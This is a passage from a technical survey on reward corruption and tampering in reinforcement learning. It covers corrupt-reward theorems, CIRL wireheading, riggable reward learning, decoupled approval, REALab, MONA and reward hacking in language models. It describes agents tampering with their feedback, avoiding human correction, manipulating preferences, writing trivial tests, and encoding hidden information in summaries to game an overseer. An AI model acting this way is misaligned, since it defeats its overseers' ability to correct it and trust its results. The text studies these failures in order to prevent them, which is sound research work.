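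The corruption function depends only on the state, so the agent gets the same wrong reading every time it returns to the shower. Some recent work on Q-learning instead assumes that errors occur at random times. In *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026), an adversary can replace the observed reward or the observed next state at each time step with some fixed probability, wherever the agent is. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) shows that such errors are manageable if they affect fewer than half of the samples. In the simplest case, where the correct readings have no noise, the agent can take the median of its readings over many visits. If a room is worth 0.3 and 40 of 100 readings are arbitrary, the other 60 are exactly 0.3, and so is the median. But if the agent takes 100 readings in the shower, all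 of them are 1, so it needs evidence about the shower from somewhere else to find the error.

### Why it isn't enough to treat rewards as evidence

If the designer assumes nothing about the corruption, no agent can do well. The section on human models mentioned the result, which is that every policy has, in some possible world, at least half of the worst possible regret. Everitt and colleagues prove it by pairing each world with a mirror image:

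1. Take any true rewards Ṙ and corruption functions C_s. In the mirror world, the true reward of each state is 1 − Ṙ(s), and the corruption function reverses this before doing what C_s did.
2. The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it acts in the same way.
3. If it earns a total of G over t steps in the original world, it earns t − G in the mirror world.
4. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy could earn in the original world. The highest total in the mirror world is then t − m. The agent's regret is M − G in the original and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror.
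5. These two regrets add up to M − m, so one of them is at least half of M − m. Choosing the original world in which M − m is largest gives the result.

The shower might therefore be as good as it looks, or the shower reading might be false and baking cakes might be better. The cake reading might also be false. Nothing the robot observes favours one of these possibilities over the others.

The designer therefore has to make some assumption about the corruption. Everitt and colleagues assume that some states are known to be safe, such as a laboratory where engineers have checked the sensors, and that at most q of the remaining states are corrupt. They reject the alternative assumption that every observed reward is close to the true one, because the errors in all their examples are large.

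These assumptions might seem to be enough for an agent that doesn't try to maximise the observed reward. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proposed such an agent, which uses its reward signal to learn what is valuable. A constraint on its actions was supposed to remove the incentive to wirehead, which means to take control of its own reward signal. A CIRL agent also treats what it observes only as evidence.

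Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent of this kind can still have almost the highest possible regret, even when at most two states are corrupt, the agent can go anywhere and stay there, and good states are plentiful. Suppose ten rooms show rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. An agent that considers correct readings more likely than false ones will settle in the room that shows 1. But it would get the same readings if that room was really worth 0.1 and the room showing 0.1 was worth 1. The agent would then lose 0.9 at every step. If it distrusts the highest reading and settles in the room that shows 0.9, that reading could be the false one instead. With n rooms, the loss per step can be as high as 1 − 1/n.

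This is a worst case. If corrupt rooms were rare and scattered at random, an agent with accurate prior beliefs would seldom choose one. But an agent looking for high rewards tends to find the places where the reading is too high. Everitt and colleagues point out that the corrupt states in their examples are exactly the ones the agent prefers, which would be very unlikely if corruption were random.

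An agent with no other source of evidence can limit the damage by choosing less greedily. A *quantilising* agent visits every state, lists those whose observed reward is above a threshold, picks one at random and stays there. Under the assumptions of the ten-room example, and with the best threshold, its average regret is at most

1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))²

If one state in a thousand is corrupt, this is about 0.06. If two rooms out of ten are corrupt, it is 0.69, which is a weak guarantee.

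Everitt and colleagues tried this on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0, and up to four others had a true reward of 0.9. With four good tiles, an ordinary Q-learning agent spent nearly all its time on the false one and earned an average true reward of 0.009. Quantilising agents earned between 0.67 and 0.77, close to the 0.72 expected from choosing at random among the four good tiles and the false one. With only one good tile, they earned between 0.05 and 0.38, depending on the threshold. Random choice works when good states greatly outnumber false ones, but it doesn't identify which states are false.

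### Seeing a state from elsewhere

The agent needs decoupled feedback to find out which states are corrupt. In Everitt and colleagues' model, an agent in state s sees the name of a randomly picked state s′ and a reward R̂_s(s′) for it. The reward is blank if s offers no information about s′. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which the reward is blank unless s′ is s.

In the model, errors depend on where the robot is, not on what it is learning about. Suppose its sensors work in the kitchen but fail in the shower. Everything it learns in the kitchen is then correct, including what it learns about the shower, but anything it learns in the shower may be wrong, even about the kitchen.

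Their smallest example has two states, say the kitchen and the workshop. Each is worth 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one of them is corrupt. It visits both rooms, and in each it observes that the kitchen is worth 0 and the workshop 1. The table gives the number of rooms that would have to be corrupt for each possible pair of true rewards. The last column gives this number for an agent that learns about each room only while it is there.

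| True rewards (kitchen, workshop) | Corrupt rooms needed, decoupled feedback | Corrupt rooms needed, ordinary rewards |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 2 | 1 (the workshop) |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 (the kitchen) |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 2 |

With decoupled feedback, only (0, 1) is possible, because every other pair would make both rooms corrupt. With ordinary rewards, the agent can rule out only (1, 0), so three reward functions remain.

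The agent was lucky that the two views agreed. If it had observed (0, 1) in the kitchen and (1, 1) in the workshop, it would know that the workshop was worth 1, but it would need a third viewpoint to tell which value for the kitchen was wrong.

### The majority vote

The general theorem uses the set of states from which the agent can observe the reward of s′. Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can learn the whole true reward function if, for every state s′, this set either

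- contains at least one state that the agent knows to be safe, or
- contains more than 2q states, where q is the largest possible number of corrupt states.

The agent can trust whatever it observes from a safe state. Without a safe state, it takes a majority vote. If q = 2, it needs five viewpoints on each state. At most two of them can be wrong, so at least three give the true reward and form a majority. With four viewpoints, two could give the true reward and two the same false value, and the vote would be tied.

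The condition can be slightly weaker if the agent remembers which states it has found to be corrupt. Suppose q = 2 and the vote on one room shows that the basement gave a false reward. The basement must be corrupt, so the agent can ignore it from then on. At most one of the remaining states is corrupt, and three of them are enough to determine the reward of any other room.

The agent also has to be able to travel between all the states, and it may take a very long time to collect the votes. In the proof it wanders at random, and the bound on the expected number of steps is

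4D · |A|^(2D) · |S|³

where D is roughly the longest time it takes to get from one state to another by the best route. For ten states, three actions and D = 5, this is about 1.2 billion steps. A sensible agent would go straight to the viewpoints it needed, so the bound only shows that the time is finite. Once the agent has learned the rewards, it can act on them indefinitely, and its average regret falls to zero. This holds for the same agent that could lose 0.9 at every step in the ten rooms. Only its evidence is different.

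### Which kinds of evidence provide enough viewpoints

Everitt and colleagues apply the theorem to four ways of learning what people value:

| Source of evidence | Viewpoints on a given state | Enough to learn its true reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | The state itself | Only if no state is corrupt |
| The person's actions (CIRL) | States from which the person could soon reach it | Often not |
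| Stories | Any state where the agent can hear a story about it | Yes, under realistic assumptions |
| Careful evaluation by a person | Safe states, such as the laboratory | Yes, one safe state is enough |

Stories and evaluations work well because people can describe a situation without being in it. For example, someone in the laboratory can tell the robot that standing in the shower all day is useless, whatever the sensor shows there.

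CIRL lies in between, because a person's action is evidence mainly about the states that could soon follow it. Suppose a building has a long row of rooms, and the person's choices reveal only how they value rooms at most one step away. Each room then has at most three viewpoints: its two neighbours and, if the person could have stayed, the room itself. A majority of three viewpoints is reliable if one of the rooms is corrupt, but not if two are. A building with ten times as many rooms would probably have more corrupt rooms, but each room would still have at most three viewpoints.

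The limit of 2q is stricter than necessary in a building like this. A corrupt room at the far end doesn't affect a vote that doesn't include it, so the agent only needs to know that most of the viewpoints on each room are good. With only three viewpoints on a room, that still leaves very little margin, since two adjacent corrupt rooms would be enough to lose a vote.

Everitt and colleagues conclude that agents drawing on several sources will be the safest. People do this themselves, learning what matters from pleasure and pain, from watching others, from stories and from their parents' judgments. For the robot, a person's behaviour in the kitchen and a direct answer to a question could both count as evidence about the shower. (A later section explains how to combine such sources.)

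### A CIRL agent that stays in the wrong room

Everitt and colleagues constructed an abstract example in which CIRL fails completely. One can picture the agent as a motorised wheelchair with a joystick, and the two states as a kitchen and a workshop. At each step, the agent can drive the person to either room or hand over control. In the kitchen, the joystick has no effect. In the workshop, the person can choose "leave" or "stay", and the results depend on an unknown number p. "Leave" takes the person to the kitchen with probability 1 − p, and "stay" takes them there by mistake with probability 0.5 − p.

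Whenever the agent hands over control in the workshop, it sees the person choose "stay", and half the time the chair rolls into the kitchen anyway. It considers two explanations:

| | The person wants to be in | The person really chooses | p | Chance of reaching the kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The joystick sensor is faulty in the workshop | The kitchen | "Leave" | 0.5 | 1 − 0.5 = 50% |
| The sensor works | The workshop | "Stay" | 0 | 0.5 − 0 = 50% |

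Both explanations predict exactly what the agent sees, so Bayes' rule leaves their probabilities unchanged. If the agent starts with a 10% probability that the sensor is faulty, it will still assign that explanation 10% after a thousand trials. Because the agent concludes that the person probably prefers the workshop, it drives them there and never hands over control again. If the sensor is faulty, the person spends every day in the room they were trying to leave, which is the highest possible regret.

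Behaviour in the kitchen can't correct the error because nothing the person does there affects where they go. The workshop is the only viewpoint on how the two rooms compare, so the agent is no better off than one that learns from ordinary rewards. If there were also a hallway with a sensor known to be reliable, where the person used the joystick to choose between the two rooms, their choice would show the agent which room they preferred.

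The unknown p is important to the example. Tom Everitt first described the example in *CIRL Wireheading* (tom4everitt, 2017), a post on the AI Alignment Forum. In that version, the agent knows the transition probabilities. An attentive agent could therefore notice that the chair left the workshop more often than it should if the person was choosing "stay", and begin to suspect the sensor. In the published example, the agent can't do this because it doesn't know how well the joystick works.

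### Does CIRL avoid wireheading?

Everitt and colleagues wrote the example to settle an argument researchers had been having informally at conferences. Some held that CIRL agents are safe from wireheading because they use observations only as evidence and gain nothing by corrupting them. Others replied that a CIRL agent sees only the actions that result from the reward function, not the function itself, so false observations can mislead it as easily as they mislead an ordinary reinforcement learner.

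In his post, Everitt takes the second side. He defines wireheading as being in a state where the observed reward differs from the true one. He argues that if reinforcement learners can reach such states, CIRL agents can reach states where they observe the person's actions wrongly. Under this definition, an agent can wirehead without planning to deceive itself.

Two readers objected to details of the example. One, posting as IAFF-User-225, noted that the agent can go from the first state to the second but the person can't. If the agent had only the person's options, its false belief about the second state would make no difference. Everitt answered that the agent doesn't need this extra option. The example would still work if chance took them to the second state and the agent could then keep them there. It depends on the person's actions in the first state revealing nothing about the second.

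The other reader, Stuart Armstrong, disliked the reliance on a misread action. He suggested replacing the person in the second state with an automatic system that always makes the same choice, which a programmer could easily introduce by mistake. The agent has no deep understanding of the difference between a person and a faulty machine. He thought a person who acts against their own preferences would make a better example. Everitt agreed that someone under the influence of drugs or propaganda could be modelled in much the same way, but he wanted an example that didn't require an irrational person. He considered misreading plausible because researchers can construct images that neural networks reliably misclassify.

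These replies don't refute the main point, since every variant produces a state in which the evidence is wrong and no other state contradicts it. But the example is quite contrived. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that building a trap for a CIRL agent takes much more work than building one for an ordinary reinforcement learner, and that CIRL agents may therefore be less vulnerable.

In a later paper, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) separate the agent's motives from its mistakes. They use causal diagrams to look for ways an agent could gain from interfering with its feedback. An ordinary reinforcement learner may gain by changing its reward function or faking its inputs. An agent that tries to maximise the person's true reward, as in CIRL, can gain from influencing the data only by making them more informative about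 that reward. The claim that a CIRL agent has no incentive to corrupt its evidence is therefore correct under certain conditions.

The conditions are that the data affect the world only through the agent's actions, reveal nothing about how the world works, and don't themselves matter to the person. The first is hard to meet in CIRL if the data are the person's own actions, because those actions change the world too. An agent that wants more informative data may also seek it in unwelcome ways. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues mention an agent that forcibly interrogates someone about their preferences.

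The same paper explains why an agent with good motives can still end up in the workshop. The agent can't learn its human model from experience, because it never sees the true reward, so the designer has to supply one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested a model of the person as Boltzmann-rational, but corrupted observations needn't look like the choices of such a person. An agent that doesn't allow for a faulty joystick will treat the joystick's readings as the person's real choices. It may then settle in a room where the joystick is already broken, even though it won't try to break the joystick itself.

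*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* makes a more pessimistic argument about idealised agents that learn their goal from observation. Suppose people give an agent a large reward to show that they are satisfied with something in the world. The agent may conclude that sending the reward satisfied them, and no observation can refute this, because every satisfying event comes with a reward. The agent then has reason to take over the process that provides the reward. In the wheelchair example, the corresponding hypothesis would be that the person wants the sensor to read "stay". A CIRL designer can exclude this hypothesis by listing only reward functions that concern the rooms, but that protection would be harder to arrange for an agent that invents its own hypotheses about what people want.

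### What can defeat the vote

The theorem treats each viewpoint as giving a number for the reward of a state, whereas a person's action gives a comparison between states. This makes a vote harder to win. Suppose three places give evidence about the kitchen, the workshop and the garage, and at most one of the three places is corrupt:

- In the hallway, the person prefers the kitchen to the workshop.
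- In the garden, they prefer the workshop to the garage.
- On the drive, they prefer the garage to the kitchen.

These preferences are circular, so if the person is consistent, one of the observations must be wrong. If the hallway observation is wrong, the workshop is the best room. If the garden observation is wrong, the garage is the best, and if the drive observation is wrong, the kitchen is. The agent can detect the error but can't rule out any room as the best. Three viewpoints would have been enough if each had given a number for every room. With comparisons, the agent needs three viewpoints on the same pair, and even a clear result would not determine the overall level of the rewards, as discussed in the section on identifiability.

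People also make random mistakes, so even correct viewpoints won't agree exactly. The agent has to average over many choices in each place before it compares places. Everitt and colleagues worked out informally which states CIRL can observe from where, and left open whether CIRL has an exact condition like the one in the theorem.

Researchers who train agents on comparisons have developed other defences. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2024) models human bias in each comparison as a separate unknown perturbation and accounts for it when fitting the reward function. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) uses a robust average whose error is at most proportional to √ε when a share ε of the data is corrupt. Its guarantees weaken when the data don't cover every situation. This is a milder version of the problem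 in the wheelchair example, where the only data comparing the two rooms were false.

A majority vote fails when every viewpoint has the same error. Someone who wrongly believes that the workshop is locked will avoid it from the hallway, the garden and anywhere else, so adding more viewpoints would not reveal the mistake. Everitt and colleagues say their limit on the number of corrupt states suits faulty sensors, and that irrational people and mistaken evaluations probably need different assumptions. The same caution applies to the favourable verdict on stories. If the agent hears one story in five rooms, it can check that it heard the story correctly, but not that the story gives a good account of what people value.

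Faults in different sensors can share a cause. Suppose five cameras of the same model each have an independent 10% chance of being wrong. The chance that all five are wrong is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If there is also a 1% chance of a software fault that affects every camera of that model, the chance rises to about one in 100. An agent that ignored this possibility would underestimate the chance that all five are wrong by a factor of about a thousand.

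Corrupt states can also support one another. Everitt's post says that requiring several sources before the agent trusts an estimate may help somewhat. But the example could be rebuilt by replacing the single corrupt state with a cluster of corrupt states that agree with each other. If five basement rooms share the same bad wiring, and the agent observes in each that the basement is wonderful, it has five sources for a false conclusion. The vote would give the right answer only with at least six good viewpoints from outside the basement. The designer would also have to know that as many as five rooms might be corrupt. The agent can't check this limit from the data, because a world with no corrupt states can look the same as one where all states are corrupt in a consistent way.

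Everitt and colleagues list several cases that their theorem doesn't cover. The agent may be wrong about which state it is in, and so attribute an observation to the wrong viewpoint. There may be too many states to visit, so the agent has to generalise from some viewpoints to others. The agent's actions may also change the corruption over time. An agent that can alter its own sensors, or influence the person whose choices it is watching, could corrupt a good viewpoint after the designer has counted it as safe.

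## Collecting feedback that the agent's actions cannot distort

Suppose the household agent asks the person every evening how satisfied they are, and learns to do more of whatever comes before a high rating. It might learn to make better coffee, or to get the person hooked on an easy game, because someone who mostly wants to play is easier to please. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar automated personal assistant to introduce what it calls the tampering problem. The agent's own actions make its evidence wrong, whereas in the previous section it walked into places where the evidence was already wrong. If the false reading is a high one, ordinary learning rewards the agent for causing it.

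In the model, the agent can send the person a query k in state s. The person's true answer is δ(s, k), but the agent receives c(s′, k, δ(s, k)), where c is a corruption function and s′ is the state that follows the agent's action. The agent's action helps determine s′, so it can change the answer the agent receives.

### An agent that picks its own lesson

In CIRL, the human's reward parameter θ stays the same throughout the game whatever the agent does, which seems to rule out manipulation. Stuart Armstrong objects in *Biased reward-learning in CIRL* that real people can be talked out of their preferences. He adds an opening step to the game in which the agent can manipulate the person, for example with tricks, drugs or effective propaganda. If it does, the person pursues one reward function from then on; otherwise they pursue another.

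Suppose the person likes freshly ground coffee, which is worth 10 to them when it turns out well, and the agent gets it right half the time. That is worth 5 on average. The agent could instead persuade them to prefer instant coffee, which it never gets wrong and which would then be worth 10 to them. It could interpret this situation in three ways:

- *The persuaded person is making a mistake.* Behaviour alone can't show which of the two preferences is the mistake, as Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem implies. A designer who could list every manipulative action wouldn't have the problem in the first place.
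- *Both preferences are genuine.* The agent then chooses the person's reward function through its first action, and it chooses instant coffee because 10 is more than 5.
- *The person always had one compound preference,* for fresh coffee unless someone persuades them otherwise. Formally, the agent is now only learning about θ, but in practice it still chooses. Its choice also depends on an arbitrary exchange rate. If the persuaded person's 10 counted as only 4 on the original scale, the agent would leave them alone, and nothing in their behaviour determines the rate.

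A reader of the post replied that CIRL may be unable to represent manipulation, since the person's state of mind would have to be a hidden part of the world that the agent can change. That seems right, but it doesn't protect the person, because an agent using the standard model would treat the persuaded person's choices as ordinary evidence about a fixed θ.

### Learning processes the agent cannot steer

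*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two properties of learning processes. A learning process takes everything the agent has done and seen, and gives a probability for each reward function. It is *riggable* if the agent's policy can change the average reward function the agent expects to end up with. It is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent's actions can't affect, so that learning is just finding out those facts.

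Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a child who chooses between banking and medicine by asking a parent, and treats the first answer as final. They simulated this on a small grid, with an agent as the child. Money, worth 10 to a future banker, is one step north of the agent, and a stethoscope, worth 1 to a future doctor, is one step south. The father is one step west and the mother two steps east. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, and the agent gives the two careers equal weight until it asks a parent. Armstrong and colleagues took the mother's answer as correct and compared this agent with one that acts on what the mother *would* say, whether or not it asks her.

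| What the agent believes about the parents | What the ordinary agent does | Reward it counts | Correct reward | Correct reward, other agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
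| They agree, but it doesn't know on what | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the agent asks the mother a question it already knows the answer to, because "banker" becomes official only when the agent hears her say it. In the second, the agent never asks, because it knows that any question would end its chance of getting the money. Both processes are riggable. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the reward functions of any riggable process can be relabelled to produce a worse failure, in which the agent follows a policy that is certain to earn less than another policy would under every reward function it is considering.

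The process in the third row is unriggable, since either parent is equally likely to give either answer. But the agent can still choose whom to ask, and it picks the nearer parent over the right one. A chess example shows how harmful such influence can be. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent is supposed to earn 1 for winning with that colour. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions without swapping the colours. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap because it then earns the reward by losing, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

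The agent in the last column of the table illustrates a general fix. Suppose someone tells an agent to maximise whatever reward function a note in an envelope will describe an hour from now. The agent can write the note itself. If the instruction refers instead to the note that *would have been* in the envelope had nobody switched the agent on, forging a note achieves nothing. Referring to that imagined world makes any learning process uninfluenceable, but the agent must be able to work out what would have happened in it. Everitt and colleagues' paper on reward tampering adds that such an agent may ignore a real correction if the person would not have made it in the imagined world. The fix is also in tension with the ordinary engineering practice of modifying a learning process while it runs, because a process that people can modify in this way will almost certainly be riggable.

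### Decoupled approval

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, take a more practical approach. Their agent learns from *approval*, a person's rating of how good an action is, including its later consequences. The rating already accounts for the future, so the agent only has to pick the action with the highest approval now. In the terms of the first section, it learns with γ = 0.

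Approval alone doesn't stop tampering. Suppose the agent can make coffee, which the person rates 1, or press a button, which the person rates 0 but which adds 10 to the next rating. If the person always rates each action just after the agent takes it, making coffee scores 1 and pressing the button scores 10.

One remedy would be for the agent to describe each action and wait for a rating before carrying it out. The rating would then arrive before the action could distort it, but someone would have to sit beside the agent all day. Decoupled approval has a similar effect without the waiting:

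1. In state s, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy, one to carry out (a) and one to ask about (k).
2. It carries out a, which leads to state s′.
3. It receives the person's approval of k, including any error that a has caused.
4. It makes k more or less likely in future according to that rating. It learns nothing about a from this step.

Suppose the agent currently presses the button half the time. The button then inflates half of all ratings, whatever they are about. Coffee gets an average rating of 1 + 5 = 6 and the button gets 0 + 5 = 5. Coffee is ahead by 1, as it would be if the button did nothing.

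The general proof assumes that the error is a number c(s′), which the agent's action may influence but which is the same for every query. Let g(k) be the gradient of log π(k | s), the direction in which to change the policy's parameters to make k more likely. The average update is then:

E[(δ(s, k) + c(s′)) g(k)]

= E[δ(s, k) g(k)] + E[c(s′)] × E[g(k)]

= E[δ(s, k) g(k)]

The second line holds because the agent drew a and k independently, which makes the error independent of the query. The third line holds because g(k) averages to zero. It does so because the probabilities of all actions must add up to one, so making some more likely makes others less likely. This leaves the update the agent would have made with honest ratings. The errors cancel only on average, so large errors still make individual updates noisy.

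Decoupled approval depends on the form of the error. Unlike the majority vote in the previous section, it doesn't need a limit on how many states are corrupt. It also doesn't need the person to recognise tampering.

Uesato and colleagues also give a Q-learning version and prove that it ends up ranking actions as the person does. This version has to correct for the agent requesting feedback on some actions more often than others. Without the correction, the agent can settle on tampering even though the feedback is the same.

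### Apples and movable blocks

The test took place in REALab, a simulated 3D world where the agent's feedback is the distance between two blocks along one axis. The agent can therefore change its own feedback by pushing or throwing a block. Moving one block corrupts a single reading, while moving the other corrupts every later reading.

In the task called Unlock Door, small apples are worth 1 each. A large apple worth 10 lies behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor, and taking it ends the episode. The best plan is to collect the small apples before going for the large one. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10. These were the results in 2020:

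| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Baseline with feedback it can't touch | 6% | 14.8 |

The baseline had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate presumably comes from bumping into them. The decoupled policy-gradient agent tampered no more often than the baseline. Adding a penalty from a trained tampering detector did not help standard reinforcement learning, because the agent eventually found ways to tamper that the detector missed.

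Most of the improvement over standard reinforcement learning came from training agents on approval for their own actions, even without decoupling. These agents had no incentive to seek out the blocks, but they threw one if they came across it while collecting apples. Decoupling removed much of this opportunistic tampering, so its benefit depends on how often agents encounter chances to tamper on the way to their goal.

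The figures are averages over three training runs for standard reinforcement learning and two for the other agents. The tampering rate varied by 20% between runs for standard reinforcement learning but by less than 3% for the other agents, so the drops from 26% to 12% and from 18% to 6% are probably real. The difference between returns of 13.4 and 13.7 is too small to be meaningful.

The approval in this experiment came from a neural network, not a person. The network had already learned the task from the true rewards, so the approval agents in effect had an expert telling them which action was best. The comparison with standard reinforcement learning is therefore rather biased in their favour, but the comparison between approval with and without decoupling is fair.

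### Where the errors stop cancelling

The proof fails if the error depends on the query. Suppose the button adds 10 only to ratings of the button. If the agent presses it on a share p of steps, the button's average rating is 10p, while coffee stays at 1. The agent will learn to press the button if p starts above 0.1 and to leave it alone if p starts below. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandising. They suspect that decoupled approval can still work when the agent seldom tries them, as in this example, but they leave the proof to later work.

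Many of the most worrying errors are of this kind. If the agent persuades someone to like instant coffee, that person's ratings will rise for serving instant coffee, not for all actions. Decoupling also cannot help if an action replaces every rating with the same number, because the ratings then contain no information.

The person also has to judge an action by consequences that may be far off. Decoupling makes this harder, because the agent usually takes a different action and the person doesn't see how the one they rated would have turned out. They would also have to make these judgments very often, since the agents in the experiment took roughly 100 million steps. Other approval-based methods, however, had learned simple games from less than 15 minutes of human feedback.

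### Rating behaviour that has not happened

A person can rate an action more easily if the agent shows them what would follow. ReQueST, a method from *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019), does this. It suits the scorched pot example because the person can rate an imagined scorched pot while the coffee is still fresh.

The agent first learns a model of how the world responds to actions, with nobody giving feedback. It then uses the model to invent sequences of behaviour, and the person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. From the labels, the agent trains several neural networks to predict the reward. It looks for sequences τ that maximise

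J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where p(τ) is how probable the sequence is according to the model, and λ controls how realistic it has to be. J stands for one of four aims, and the agent invents a sequence for each in turn:

- sequences on which the reward networks disagree most;
- sequences with the highest predicted reward, which reveal mistakes that the agent would otherwise exploit;
- sequences with the lowest predicted reward, to check that the agent has the right idea of what is unsafe;
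- sequences unlike any the person has labelled.

In one test, the agent trained in the corner of a square near its goal and later had to start from the opposite corner, next to a trap. While learning the reward, ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state without entering any of them, and the finished agent never fell into the trap. Agents that asked only about their actual behaviour learned to recognise no unsafe states and failed 75% of the time. The test's design made this almost inevitable, because those agents hardly ever got near the trap in training, but the result still shows that hypothetical questions can teach an agent about unsafe states it has not visited.

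The people in these experiments were simulated too, and each result comes from only three runs. Unlike simulated people, real people might find a question confusing. Reddy and colleagues found that the agent had to ask about unrealistic situations to succeed in the trap test, but in a car-racing game it did best when it asked only about sequences that were possible according to its model of the world. They trained this model on random behaviour, which can itself lead to unsafe states, though they suggest using recordings of safe behaviour and past accidents instead.

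Asking the person about imagined sequences in advance keeps the agent's real actions from distorting the answers. But if the agent later finds a form of tampering that the person failed to recognise in those sequences, or that never appeared in them, the method does not discourage it.

### Judging the future by today's reward function

A related danger is that the agent rewrites its reward function or prevents people from correcting it. Everitt and colleagues analyse an older idea for addressing this, *current-reward-function optimisation*, in which the agent predicts where each plan would lead and scores the result with its current reward function. The agent gains nothing by rewriting the function so that everything scores highly, because it would still score that plan with the current function.

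Their example is a grid with rocks and diamonds. The person wants diamonds in the goal area, but the agent's reward function mistakenly favours rocks. The person will correct it if the agent passes them, and there are also two tiles on which the agent can change the function itself. A standard agent makes both rocks and diamonds valuable and collects everything. What a current-reward agent does depends on how it expects to behave later:

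- If it takes into account that a corrected function would change its future actions, it avoids the person and collects rocks, since a future self that wanted diamonds would be bad for rock collecting.
- If it plans as though its present function will guide all its future actions, it has no reason to avoid the person or to seek them out. It passes them, accepts the correction and collects diamonds.

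The second design is better if people may need to correct the agent, and the first is better if accidental changes are the greater danger. Neither makes the agent seek correction, whereas a CIRL agent that trusted the person would visit them as soon as possible to learn θ. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the approaches, so that the agent actively learns about the reward but doesn't resist changes to how it learns. The agent could still feed false observations to an unchanged reward function, for instance by taping a picture of a diamond over its camera. That problem needs a separate remedy.

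### What has followed for language models

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), the closest later work on language models, uses an overseer's approval but not a separate query. It trains an agent only on each step's immediate reward and the overseer's forecast of how useful that step will be later. This removes the incentive to use one step to set up cheating in the next.

The researchers tested MONA on Gemini 1.5 Flash in two tasks with two steps each. In one, the model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but trivial tests that almost any program would pass. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on thorough tests it had never seen. In the other task, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning nationality, then decided from the summary alone. The researchers had built the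 data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. Ordinary training, but not MONA, taught the model to hide the nationality in the summary's tone, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.

In a variation on the loan task, the researchers let a frozen model finish the task and used the resulting reward, instead of an overseer's forecast, as approval for the summary. They describe this as conceptually related to decoupled approval, since the model in training no longer controls the later step. The cheating returned, as the model learned to write summaries whose tone steered the frozen model's decision. This shows that approval is only safe from distortion if it doesn't depend on what the agent's action causes. It doesn't refute Uesato and colleagues' method, in which a person rates an action drawn separately from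 the one carried out. Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge that a MONA agent can still gain by misleading the overseer within a single step, which is the problem decoupling was meant to solve.

Forecasts from a trained model would cost less than a person's, but they remain largely untested. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tried them in the grid world from the MONA paper, where an agent should push one box into a hole but can block a camera and score twice. In the published results, ordinary training led to cheating 91.5% of the time, and MONA with perfect approval never did. Heath's best agent with learned approval didn't cheat either, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for perfect approval. It had trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million for the original agents, so it hadn't had much chance to learn to cheat.

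The problem is easy to find in language models. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned classic safety grid worlds into text. In a tomato-watering task where an agent can exploit its observations, GPT-5-mini earned an observed reward of 13.26 but only 3.41 on the hidden measure of what the designers wanted. Training smaller models on the observed reward widened such gaps. Some of the failures occurred because the prompts didn't explain the tasks. In a boat-racing task, telling one model its goal raised its hidden score from −9 to 22, still well below the 48 that another model reached without being told. Larger models, finer-grained credit for individual actions and prompts to explore did not solve the problem. Çağatan and Zhao did not try decoupled feedback, and as of December 2026 nobody appears to have published a direct test of decoupled approval on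 language-model agents.

Such a test would need to include errors that depend on the query. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes one that arises in ordinary RLHF, where people compare the model's own answers. If the model's better answers also tend to promote a certain brand, people will prefer those answers for their quality. The comparisons don't record why, so training can reinforce the promotion as well. Drawing the rated answer separately from the one the model acts on would not remove this error, because the promotion is part of the answer being rated.

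## Adding evidence from past choices, instructions and text

If the shoes by a front door stand in a neat row, someone probably likes them that way, and an agent can infer this even when nobody is at home. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) uses this example to argue that people constantly reveal their preferences, often without meaning to. The paper proposes a single way of interpreting all such evidence, so that an agent can combine what it learns from a row of shoes, an instruction and a push.

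### What the person could have done instead

Jeon and colleagues treat every piece of evidence as a choice. To interpret it, the agent needs a list C of everything the person could have done, and a *grounding* ψ, which translates each option into the behaviour it stands for. The Boltzmann formula then gives the probability of the option the person chose, c, under each reward function r:

P(c | r, C) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′)))

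The sum runs over all options c′ in C. If an option could stand for several behaviours, the agent uses their average reward.

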